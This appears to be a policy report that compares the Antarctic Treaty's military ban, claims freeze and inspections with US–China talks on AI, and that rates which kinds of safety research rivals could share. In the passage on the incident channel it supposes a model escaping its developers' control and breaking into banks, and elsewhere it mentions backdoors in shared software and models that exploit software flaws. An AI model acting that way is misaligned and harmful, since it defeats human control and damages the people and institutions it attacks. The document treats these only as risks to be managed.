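A 1934 dispute shows what the second rule changed. In *One century of US policy toward Antarctica*, the former US diplomat William Muntean (2025) describes how the British ambassador complained about American expeditions in territory that Britain and New Zealand claimed. The Americans had a post office there, used American stamps and had not applied for a radio licence. A government with a claim to protect had reason to object even to trivial things, because its silence might later count as consent. Under Article IV, a foreign post office has no such legal effect, so governments don't need to object to one.

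The freeze also made the military ban more important. Seven countries had agreed not to enforce their claims. According to *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, they insisted on Articles I and V because they did not want a rival to threaten their homelands from land they could no longer control. In this sense, the treaty was a linked bargain of the kind Sebenius described, since the claimants might have refused the freeze without the ban.

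Security stayed on the agenda afterwards. Article IX provides for regular meetings and lists subjects for discussion, beginning with the "use of Antarctica for peaceful purposes only" and including inspection. Members can therefore raise a suspected military violation at any meeting, which members of an AI safety body that excluded security disputes could not do.

### Why Washington and Moscow accepted it

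By the 1950s, Argentina, Britain and Chile had overlapping claims in Antarctica, and British and Argentine parties clashed at Hope Bay in 1952. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised no country's claim and reserved the right to make their own. The United States had secretly considered making one for about twenty years.

Neither superpower had much military use for Antarctica. The historian Peter Beck writes in *Fifty years on* that it had a "negative strategic utility", meaning that governments mainly wanted to keep it from their rivals. In October 1959 *The New York Times* warned that the Soviet Union could use launching pads there to blackmail the southern hemisphere. Beck points out that the missiles and submarines of the day, and the Antarctic weather, made this unrealistic, but officials read such articles and many Americans shared the fear.

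John Heap, who worked on polar affairs at the British Foreign Office for nearly thirty years, thought a "fear of chaos" over the claims was a main reason for the treaty. He warned against believing the negotiators acted out of altruism. He wrote that they gained little from the treaty, but "what they all variously stood to lose without it made the exercise worthwhile".

The Soviet Union had another reason to sign. The United States had left it out of a 1948 plan for the continent, and the Soviets responded by building stations there, including one in the territory Australia claimed. The Diplomat's *The Antarctic Treaty System* says Moscow saw the treaty as a victory because it established that nobody could settle questions about Antarctica without including the Soviet Union as an equal. America's military chiefs had objected to inviting the Soviets. Officials who favoured an invitation replied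 that the Soviets were already in Antarctica and that "failure to invite them would not cause them to leave".

Scientific cooperation mattered too. All twelve future signatories worked in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year, an 18-month research programme in 1957 and 1958. The failed plan of 1948 is a rough test of how much difference this made. Most of the claimants rejected that plan at once, even though they already had competing claims. Muntean identifies two Antarctic changes that help explain why they accepted in 1958. The research programme had shown that rivals could work side by side, and Washington had adopted the Chilean Julio Escudero's idea that countries could keep their claims without enforcing them.

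A functionalist can fairly count this as spillover, because a technical programme came first and a security agreement followed. But diplomats, not scientists, settled the security questions, in sixty confidential meetings and then a six-week conference. The science was also partly political. In July 1959 Henry Dater, an American official, called science "the shield" behind which his country protected its prestige in Antarctica.

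The negotiators were also lucky with their timing. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had visited the United States that September. Five months after the signing, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and relations collapsed. The US Senate still approved the treaty in 1960, by 66 votes to 21. Opponents, who doubted that the Soviets would keep their word, wanted the United States to claim territory instead.

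### An inspection in practice

Herman Phleger, the chief American negotiator, told senators that Antarctic inspections would give practical experience for later agreements on nuclear testing and disarmament. New Zealand carried out the first inspection in 1963, at two American stations, and an American team visited Soviet stations the next year. Secretary of State Dean Rusk instructed that team to preserve friendly relations. It probably helped that an American ally had inspected American stations first, since Moscow could hardly treat the visits as aimed only at itself. But the Soviet Union made little use of its own right to inspect, and CSIS links this to Soviet opposition to inspections elsewhere.

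Muntean led an American inspection in 2020 that included the Chinese station now called Qinling, then under construction on Inexpressible Island. In December 2019 the United States gave the other members its inspectors' names, as the treaty requires, but not their destinations. The team included security officials and specialists in polar research and the environment. It travelled on the Coast Guard ship *Polar Star*, according to HSToday's *U.S. Government Team Conducts Inspections in Antarctica*, and as a courtesy told three stations it was coming about 36 hours before it reached the first. New Zealand claims the area, but the Americans did not tell it where they were going, because under the treaty no claimant can block an inspection.

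The inspectors went wherever they wanted. They found no weapons, explosives or military equipment at the Chinese site or at the South Korean and Italian stations nearby. Those two stations had military personnel, which Article I of the treaty allows. The team reported no breach of the rules on peaceful use and urged China to complete an environmental evaluation, which it did in October 2021. The United States then published the report.

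Rivals have even carried out inspections together. In January 2012, a team of Americans and Russians inspected other countries' Antarctic stations. The US State Department (2012) called it the first joint inspection by either country.

Such visits are rare because they are expensive. *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (Muntean, 2026) reports that after 2020 the United States did not inspect again until January 2026, when a team arrived unannounced at Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations. Advance notice is supposed to cover the periods between visits, but members often fail to give it. By 2023 only 10 of the 29 consultative parties had filed every annual report for the previous ten years. China filed none between 2017 and 2022, and almost no party supplied the required details on military personnel and equipment.

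### Deadlock, antennas and new stations

The consultative parties decide by consensus, and at the Hiroshima meeting they could not agree on several prominent questions. A large majority wanted to give emperor penguins special protection because their sea ice is shrinking. China and Russia opposed it, according to Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord*. Canada, Belarus and Turkey asked for voting rights but did not get them. In October 2026 a separate commission under the treaty system failed for the tenth year to create new marine reserves, as Heilprin (2026) reported in *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*.

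The Strategist's *Amid discord and disagreement, the Antarctic Treaty System is failing* (2026) cites all this as evidence of decay. It adds that Russia submitted three working papers (the documents in which members propose action) in 2024 and one in 2026, while China submitted one and then none. These counts are weak evidence because China never submitted many, but they fit the wider complaint that both countries now block more than they propose.

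The disputes in Hiroshima were mostly about wildlife, tourism and membership. The treaty's security rules still hold, although a functionalist would expect rivals to agree on subjects like these before they agreed on security. One reason is that the military ban and the freeze on territorial claims are already in force. Any one consultative party can block an amendment that would weaken the ban, just as it can block a new measure to protect penguins.

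All 29 consultative parties, including Russia, attended the meeting, according to the *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Arctic Council's ministers, by contrast, have not met since before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine accused Russia of detaining a Ukrainian Antarctic scientist on false charges and Russia denied it, but the session continued. Members also welcomed the American report on its January inspection, which covered Russian and Chinese stations. A forum can therefore keep meeting in wartime even when its agenda includes security. It may help that Russia is an original signatory with its own vote, and that Antarctica is very far from the war. The treaty had already survived a war between two of its members in 1982, when Argentina and Britain fought over islands just north of the area it covers.

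Equipment with both civilian and military uses is a more serious problem for the military ban. China plans satellite antennas for Qinling that could serve research or military intelligence, as Funaiole notes in *China Makes Progress on Its Fifth Antarctic Research Station*. The antennas might intercept signals from Australia and New Zealand and track rockets launched there, according to an assessment cited by The Soufan Center (2026). American, Russian and European satellite systems raise similar questions. An inspector can confirm that an antenna exists but can't tell from its appearance who uses the data. The Diplomat therefore calls for explicit rules on which dual-use technology members may install.

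RAND's *Arctic Governance Is in Trouble. The Antarctic Could Be Next* (2022) observes that a country might be unable to do much about a treaty breach even if it detected one, because the treaty system offers little beyond diplomacy.

China and Russia are expanding as well. China has opened three of its five stations since 2009. In March 2025 the two countries announced new stations near each other in Marie Byrd Land, which no country claims, according to the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy. *China startet 43. wissenschaftliche Antarktis-Expedition* (2026) reports that a Chinese expedition that set out in November 2026 is due to finish Qinling station and survey sites connected with the Marie Byrd Land station. Under Article IV, none of this building can support a territorial claim. But stations also bring scientific standing, access to fisheries and a place for antennas, and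 the freeze on claims gives countries no reason to forgo those. *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), from the Polish research centre OSW, finds that China is mainly interested in marine resources for now, and that its research facilities also play an important role in its rivalry with the United States in space.

### Comparing Antarctica with AI

Historians of the treaty do not discuss AI, so the comparison is an inference. The treaty as a whole seems a poor model for AI cooperation, though on each point of comparison some smaller part of the AI problem looks more like Antarctica.

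In 1959 Washington and Moscow banned something that each feared more from the other than it wanted for itself, and neither had to give up a weapon or a base it valued. Both governments now expect large military advantages from AI, and their armed forces already use it, so a general ban would require them to give up far more. Some uses, however, have the "negative utility" that Beck describes. Neither government wants to hand a nuclear launch decision to a machine, but each would worry if the other did. The Antarctic precedent fits a narrow ban on such a use, especially if governments agree on it before anyone has built the system.

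Antarctica is also unusually easy to inspect. It has about 80 stations, according to CSIS's *What Can the United States Do to Counter Growing Chinese and Russian Influence in Antarctica?*, mostly near the coast, and nobody can hide an airfield on the ice for long. Governments gave up little by opening their stations to inspectors, since they had few secrets there. An AI laboratory may hold its country's most valuable technology, and an inspector with complete freedom of access could steal it. A large data centre is as visible as a polar station, but nobody can tell from the building whether the computers inside are being used to model the weather or plan a cyberattack. The antennas at Qinling pose the same problem, and the treaty's inspections work least well there.

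A third difference is that private companies build the leading AI models. Governments ran most Antarctic expeditions in 1959, so they could promise restraint on their own behalf. A government that promised restraint on AI would also need the power to impose it on companies. Antarctica has itself become harder to govern as businesses have arrived. About 120,000 tourists traveled there in the 2024–25 season, and treaty members have still not agreed on a framework for managing them. The fishing industry's interest in krill has also complicated the talks on marine reserves.

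Finally, Antarctica changed slowly enough for diplomats to keep up. The treaty entered into force in June 1961, three years after President Eisenhower's invitation in May 1958, and the situation on the continent had changed little in that time. An AI agreement that took as long might describe systems that nobody used any more. Satellite navigation took decades to blur the treaty's line between research and military activity, and members have yet to redraw it. AI could blur a similar line in months. An AI agreement would need a faster way to update its technical rules than a vote in which every member has a veto, although two rival governments would probably still insist on a veto over anything that restricted their armed forces.

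### Freezing the chip dispute

Article IV is the part of the treaty that would be easiest to apply elsewhere, because it requires no inspection and does not depend on anything specific to Antarctica. The United States and China could write a similar clause for export controls on chips, with a counterpart to each of Article IV's three rules.

The first would be the easiest. Joint testing would not count as Chinese acceptance of the controls or as an American admission that they were unjustified, so officials in both countries could defend the talks against critics who accused them of conceding the argument.

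The second rule stops activity in Antarctica from strengthening a territorial claim. A similar rule for AI would stop either government from using what it learned in the safety talks as grounds for a new restriction, which would partly address Cai Cuihong's concern. It would be harder to enforce than the Antarctic rule, because Washington could impose the same restriction and give another reason.

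The third rule, against new claims, would become a promise of no new controls, which is harder to define. A territorial claim is a fixed area on a map, so everyone knows what it means to leave it unchanged, but chips improve every year. If Washington kept its limit at the performance of today's H200, Chinese buyers would fall further behind each time Nvidia released a faster chip. If it promised instead to keep the gap constant, it would have to license better chips every year. Beijing would probably object to the first version and Washington to the second, so negotiators would have to settle part of the chip dispute before they could freeze it. The first two rules avoid that problem, and the governments could adopt them without the third.

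## Whether narrow US–China talks survive quarrels outside them

In the past five years, the United States and China have worked together on climate change, illegal drugs and safety at sea while quarrelling over Taiwan and technology. Keeping security disputes off the agenda did not reliably protect this work. In August 2022, much of it stopped within days because of a visit to Taiwan that had nothing to do with climate or drugs.

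### The climate talks that stopped over Taiwan

President Biden's climate envoy, John Kerry, wanted to treat climate change as a separate issue that the two governments could work on whatever else divided them. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, rejected this in a video call with Kerry on 1 September 2021. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Wang said Washington hoped climate cooperation would be an oasis, but an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert too. He said climate cooperation could not be separated from the wider relationship.

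The United States and China issued a joint declaration on climate change at the Glasgow climate conference in November 2021. Nine months later, a dispute over Taiwan interrupted that cooperation. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022, and on 5 August the Chinese foreign ministry announced eight countermeasures. China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal immigrants.

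Some of this work resumed much sooner than the rest.

| Subject | What China stopped in August 2022 | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Talks between the two envoys | November 2022, after the presidents met in Bali |
| Defence policy | Regular talks between defence officials | January 2024 |
| Illegal drugs | Joint work against trafficking | January 2024 |
| Safety at sea | Meetings under a 1998 military maritime agreement | April 2024 |
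| Regional commands | Talks between senior commanders | September 2024 |

The climate talks dealt with emissions, not armed forces or Taiwan, so they were about as good an example of a carve-out as diplomacy offers, yet they still stopped for three months. Restricting what delegates discuss can't stop a government from cancelling the meeting to make a point about something else.

The climate talks recovered quickly, while the military talks took between 17 and 25 months, a difference that a supporter of carve-outs could cite. But drug enforcement is also a civilian subject, and cooperation on it took about as long to recover as the defence policy talks did. It resumed as part of a bargain in which the US Commerce Department lifted trade restrictions on a Chinese police forensic institute in November 2023. Washington had imposed the restrictions over human rights abuses in Xinjiang, and Beijing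 had called them an obstacle to working together on drugs. The two governments thus restored a narrow form of cooperation by linking it to another dispute, which a strict carve-out rules out.

The maritime meetings, where officers reviewed dangerous encounters between ships and aircraft, are the closest US–China equivalent of the annual reviews under the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. The American and Soviet navies kept their agreement going through the invasion of Afghanistan, but China cancelled the maritime meetings over a politician's visit. This weakens the hope that practical military talks would survive where civilian ones did not.

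Some cooperation survived August 2022. Three weeks after the suspensions, Chinese regulators signed an agreement with the American audit watchdog that let its inspectors examine accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. Without it, roughly 200 Chinese companies risked losing their listings on American stock exchanges, so Beijing had a great deal to lose from stopping those talks. Washington had pressed for cooperation on climate, drugs and safety at sea, so suspending it put pressure on the Americans while harming China less. The foreign ministry did not explain its choices, so this motive is inferred from which talks stopped and which continued, but it fits the evidence better than the division between civilian and military subjects.

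Washington has also used meetings this way. In February 2023 Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing because a Chinese surveillance balloon had drifted over the United States, and he did not go until June.

### Arms control in July 2024

In November 2023, American and Chinese officials met in Washington for their first arms control consultations in years. They did not hold a second round. On 17 July 2024, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian announced that China would hold off on discussing one, and he blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. The US State Department replied that China was following Russia's lead in refusing to discuss arms control while other disputes remained.

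Taiwan was the stated reason for suspending both the climate talks, which excluded security, and the talks that were only about security. Supporters of starting with security therefore cannot claim that security talks are safer from outside quarrels.

The July 2024 suspension did not include the AI talks, which had begun two months earlier. Six weeks after the suspension, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met Wang Yi in Beijing. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* records that they agreed to arrange a second round of AI talks as well as video calls between military commanders. The commanders spoke in September, but the second round of AI talks did not take place while Biden was president.

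### From Geneva to Lima

At their summit in California in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI, and the two delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. The foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation, with support from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission and the internet regulator.

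The two governments also had different ideas of what the meeting was for. Geopolitechs reports that Washington treated it as a specialised channel for managing AI risks from a national security perspective, while Beijing treated it more as a central part of the whole relationship, somewhat like the earlier climate talks. That comparison is a reason to doubt that the AI talks will last. If Beijing values them partly as a sign of good relations, suspending them is an obvious way to show that relations have worsened, as it did with the climate talks in 2022.

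American officials tried to limit the agenda in Geneva by telling reporters before the meeting that US technology controls were not up for negotiation. The Chinese delegates objected to the controls anyway, and the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI. Security disputes can be left out only if both sides agree to it, and they did not agree in Geneva. Camp and Bachman describe the results of the Geneva process as modest.

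The most important result came from the presidents' meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, where Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments included the commitment in their official accounts of the meeting.

The United States and China agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, despite their quarrel over Taiwan. Four months earlier, China had frozen the arms control talks, the natural forum for such a statement, and only three weeks before Lima the United States had approved another large arms sale to Taiwan. One reason they still agreed may be that the statement required little of either side, since both already followed the policy, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out.

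The AI talks then lapsed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without an official dialogue despite the technology's rapid progress and a growing number of incidents. Neither government announced a suspension, though China had announced suspensions of climate and arms control talks. Biden left office two months after the Lima meeting. In 2025 Trump escalated a trade war, and China restricted exports of rare earths in return. That quarrel probably made AI talks harder to arrange, but they may also have lapsed because neither government wanted them enough, a problem that excluding security disputes does not solve.

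### A return through the Treasury

Interest in talks revived in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both countries. According to Fudan University, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 6 May that the two governments were considering an official AI dialogue, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side.

Relations were far from friendly at the time. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists some of what happened around Trump's visit to Beijing that month:

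- Washington sanctioned three Chinese companies for supplying satellite images that helped Iran attack American forces.
- It also sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil, and Beijing ordered companies not to comply.
- Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal advanced AI from American companies.
- Two days before Trump landed, prosecutors unsealed charges against a Californian mayor for acting as an illegal agent of China.

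The visit went ahead, and the presidents agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed the agreement on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The accusation of AI theft concerned the technology the talks would cover, but it did not prevent the agreement.

Vague wording may have helped. Both governments said the summit aimed for a relationship of "strategic stability", but Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their accounts and concluded that they meant different things by it. Washington stressed commercial deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine for the relationship. She calls this a "mutually useful ambiguity". It makes agreement easier, but it lets the two sides disagree later about what would break the agreement.

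Bessent said in May that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state groups and could begin within four to eight weeks. They took about four months to begin. In July, Quartz reported that the governments had not yet agreed on attendees, a venue or an agenda. One source said China needed another month to decide which officials to send. China wanted technical rather than political talks this time, after sending mainly political and foreign policy officials to Geneva.

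The first exchange, held on 20 September during the New York trade talks between Bessent and He Lifeng, was not very technical. The Xinhua report in China Daily covered AI in a single sentence at the end. Before the meeting, Domino Theory had raised the possibility that it would turn into an argument over export controls and the copying of American models. If it did, neither side let that spoil the presidents' summit later that week.

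The 2022 audit agreement suggests a possible advantage of putting AI into trade talks. Beijing wants lower tariffs, so it has a reason to keep meeting Bessent even when it is angry about something else. The AI talks benefit as long as they are part of those meetings. If they moved to a separate body, they would lose that protection but be safer from a breakdown over tariffs.

### Two texts for one agreement

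Trump and Xi met in Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a list of outcomes that included AI, and the Chinese government published its own list the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both texts.

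| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

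The U.S. and Chinese texts match closely enough to show that officials negotiated the wording. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese text never uses the term.

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the difference between the two names may be harmless. But many researchers reserve the term for systems far more capable than people. A Chinese official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident with an ordinary drone program could say that the American text covers only "SI incidents". The governments could prevent this by writing down which systems they mean.

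Neither text mentions weapons, chips or Taiwan, and neither says that the dialogue must avoid them. The agreement therefore has no equivalent of the Arctic Council's footnote. The Chinese list does keep military matters separate. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) puts AI seventh of eight items, then adds after the eighth that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also treats the AI channel and the military memorandum as separate results, and notes that the Chinese statement gave few details.

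On paper, the governments had chosen separate tracks. But according to Lonergan, the American side had proposed in New York that the countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Such an incident could easily involve the armed forces.

### An incident channel without rules

The incident channel is the most concrete part of the agreement, and its usefulness depends on details the governments have not made public. Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 17 November the outlet found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Berkowitz had pointed out in September that nobody had said which incidents would be serious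 enough to report or what a notification would contain.

These gaps matter most during a quarrel. If an American model escaped its developers' control and began breaking into Chinese banks, an official in Washington would have to decide whether this counted as an incident, find someone authorised to send the warning, and hope that someone in Beijing was authorised to answer. The two sides might sort this out by telephone if relations were good, but during a quarrel the Chinese official might treat the warning as cover for an attack, or refuse to answer without a superior's permission.

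The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008. When the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and the Chinese side declined. Its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a call. The ministry made the conversation conditional on American conduct, as governments do with summits, but this is a poor way to run an emergency line.

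The September texts contain no promise to keep the AI channel open during a dispute. Such a promise would be easy to break, but it would let officials answer a call without appearing to concede anything, since their government had already agreed to it. The 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents worked this way because it required notification.

### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

The presidents met again on 19 November at a gathering of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China. The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) had reported in October that officials had discussed making AI cooperation one of the results. After the meeting, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described an agreement on minimum safeguards. Trump said he and Xi had talked about superintelligence with strong interest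 but had not gone into how to define it.

The military part came from Bessent, in a television interview the next day. His wording, as quoted by AsiaOne, shifted during the interview. He began by saying the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

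The broadest of these promises would cover a missile defence system that fires at an incoming rocket faster than a person can react. The narrowest would exempt that system and cover only the decision to start a large operation, which governments would hardly give to a machine anyway. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi endorsed for nuclear weapons in 2024, because a person who approves a computer's recommendation in two seconds is involved in the decision but may not control it. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

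China's account does not confirm it. Xinhua's report on the meeting, republished in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), quotes Xi as saying the countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The report does not mention military decisions. The phrase was not new in November. Xi had said in September that AI must stay under human control, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

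Bessent may be right despite the omission, since Xi may have agreed in private to something his government preferred not to publish. Or Bessent may have read a military promise into a general principle. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published the nuclear commitment, so each could hold the other to it. If a Chinese drone swarm attacked without human approval, Beijing could say it had never promised anything about drone swarms. For now, the Shenzhen understanding is much weaker evidence of restraint than the Lima statement.

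The AI talks, though led by a finance minister, never excluded military questions. The presidents, not Bessent's negotiators, reached the military understanding. But Bessent ran the American side of the AI talks, counted the understanding among the trip's main achievements, and said that competition over AI would not affect it. Someone who wanted to keep security disputes strictly out of the AI talks would have assigned the two subjects to different officials.

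### The chip rule that did not stop the summit

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres. Bessent said afterwards that remote access to such chips had been "curtailed", AsiaOne reports.

In Geneva, Beijing had already objected to American chip controls. Now it had a new grievance about AI itself, in the same week as a meeting on AI in China. Xi met Trump anyway, and the Chinese account of their conversation does not mention chips. Bessent said the presidents did not discuss spying allegations involving Nvidia.

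Xi may have kept the meeting and the AI dialogue for reasons other than the exclusion of disputes from them. The rule was public, so he could have cancelled either one in response without raising chips in the talks. But China was hosting the Pacific leaders, and the two governments still had to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce. AsiaOne expected both questions to wait for a fourth meeting between the presidents, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If China hoped to gain something there, it had good reason to put up with the rule in November.

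The same explanation fits May, when the sanctions and the accusations of theft did not stop Trump's visit. These quarrels were all about technology, trade, espionage or Iran, whereas the suspensions of 2022 and 2024 were about Taiwan. Beijing still ties cooperation to that dispute. In September Xi told Trump that American caution over the island would lay a "solid foundation" for strategic cooperation. In Shenzhen he urged Washington to keep acting correctly on Taiwan and avoid "major setbacks" in relations. According to Xinhua, Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence.

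Even a quarrel over Taiwan doesn't always stop diplomacy. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved more than $10 billion in arms sales to Taiwan, far more than the sales that preceded the 2024 suspension. Beijing sanctioned American arms companies but still received Trump five months later. No AI talks were under way at the time, so it is unclear whether Beijing would have suspended them.

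Judging by events in 2026, further chip controls would probably not end the AI talks while Beijing still expected to gain something from trade. Another large arms sale to Taiwan, or a visit there like Pelosi's, would be more likely to end them, and leaving Taiwan off the agenda would not prevent such a sale or visit.

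## Whether safety can be separated from security in AI

The Arctic Council's footnote was fairly easy to apply because polar scientists and naval officers mostly do different work. AI work isn't divided this way, because the same general-purpose model can write a bank's software, find the flaws in it and help an army plan an operation. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which also sell their models to the public.

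Anthropic found that one of its general-purpose models, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws without human help. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would soon release its Astra model widely, although the model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company planned to limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. OpenAI was dividing access to one model by user because it did not have separate civilian and military models.

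Officials in Beijing also treat American commercial models as a security matter. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He did not accuse anyone of using them against China.

The leading AI models are dual-use, so excluding every dual-use technology from cooperation would leave an AI safety body with almost nothing to study. But members of such a body can exchange information about models without sharing the models themselves. Only some of that information would help a rival's armed forces or spies, so governments may still be able to share the rest.

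### Four risks and four kinds of research

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, tried to sort safety research by how risky it would be to share. They first looked at why rivals have cooperated on strategic technology before, such as to manage a danger that neither could handle alone or to split the cost of a space station. They then reviewed American and Chinese cooperation on AI and found far more of it between universities than between governments. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than in any other foreign country.

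Drawing on game theory, the team listed four risks that a government might see in working with a rival:

- Joint research could make potentially dangerous AI more capable everywhere. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, has made them both safer and more useful.
- It could help the rival catch up, through the results or through the knowledge and equipment that the partners share.
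- It could expose secrets outside AI. Researchers who want to estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's networks may need to know those networks' weak points.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor, or secret way in, in software that both sides use.

The researchers then chose four areas where cooperation had begun or had prominent supporters, and judged how much each risk applied to each area. Verification covers ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Protocols are agreed written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure covers shared computers and research software. Evaluations are tests of what models can do and how safely they behave.

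| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Rival catches up | Secrets exposed | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

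Bucknall and colleagues consider protocols and verification the safer areas. Protocols mostly contain what everyone already knows. Verification checks a claim that a developer has already made, so the partners can agree in advance what a check will reveal. Shared infrastructure is riskier because a computer that runs safety experiments can also train a weapon. Evaluations are riskier because testers need specialist knowledge of the danger and try to get the best possible performance out of a model, which is also what its developer wants.

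The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement, not on experiments. The ratings cover only the risks of cooperation, not the benefits, so an area may look safe partly because the partners would learn little from it. All 22 researchers worked at Western institutions, and a Chinese team might have rated the risks differently. A country that is behind in AI has less reason to fear that its rival will catch up, and perhaps more reason to fear inspectors.

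The ratings also don't show the large differences within each area. The team notes that testing whether a model produces false or biased content reveals little of military value, while testing its ability to attack networks may reveal a lot. A body that allowed protocols and banned evaluations would lose many harmless tests. The "moderate" rating for cyber evaluations may now be too low, since the team published its ratings a year before Mythos alarmed officials in both countries.

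### Sharing tests and sharing results

Suppose an American laboratory wants to know whether its new model can break into a company's network. To share its testing method, the laboratory would describe the isolated practice network it built, the time and tools it gave the model, and how it scored the attempts. It might also explain how it made sure the model had not seen the answers during training. A Chinese laboratory could use this to test its own model, but would learn nothing about the American one.

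Much of this knowledge is already public. The British government's AI safety institute and a foundation in Singapore have each released free testing software, and in 2024 an international network of AI safety institutes used both programs in a joint trial.

Some parts of a testing method are more sensitive than others. The techniques testers use to draw out a model's full ability can also improve it in ordinary use. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A government could also use a hacking test to build a better hacking model, by training the model until its score rose. However, a laboratory can explain how a test works without sharing its best techniques or its most dangerous test questions.

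Test results give away more, because a rival can learn from a score how good an unreleased model is at attacking networks, and therefore how worried to be. A full record of a successful attack may be close to a set of instructions for repeating it. Such records are also useful training material. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that American security agencies accuse Chinese companies of distillation. A laboratory that handed over its complete test records would give away some of what those agencies want to protect.

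Governments can therefore often share a test even when they cannot share its results. The planned US–China exchange of best practices for testing models fits this pattern because it concerns methods.

Safety testing is easier to separate from security when the models have already been released. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety and published what they found, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). They used only publicly available models, which each could have tested without the other's help. American researchers can likewise test the many Chinese models that anyone may download. Governments would most like to see each other's results on models that nobody outside the laboratory can use yet, and those results are the hardest to share.

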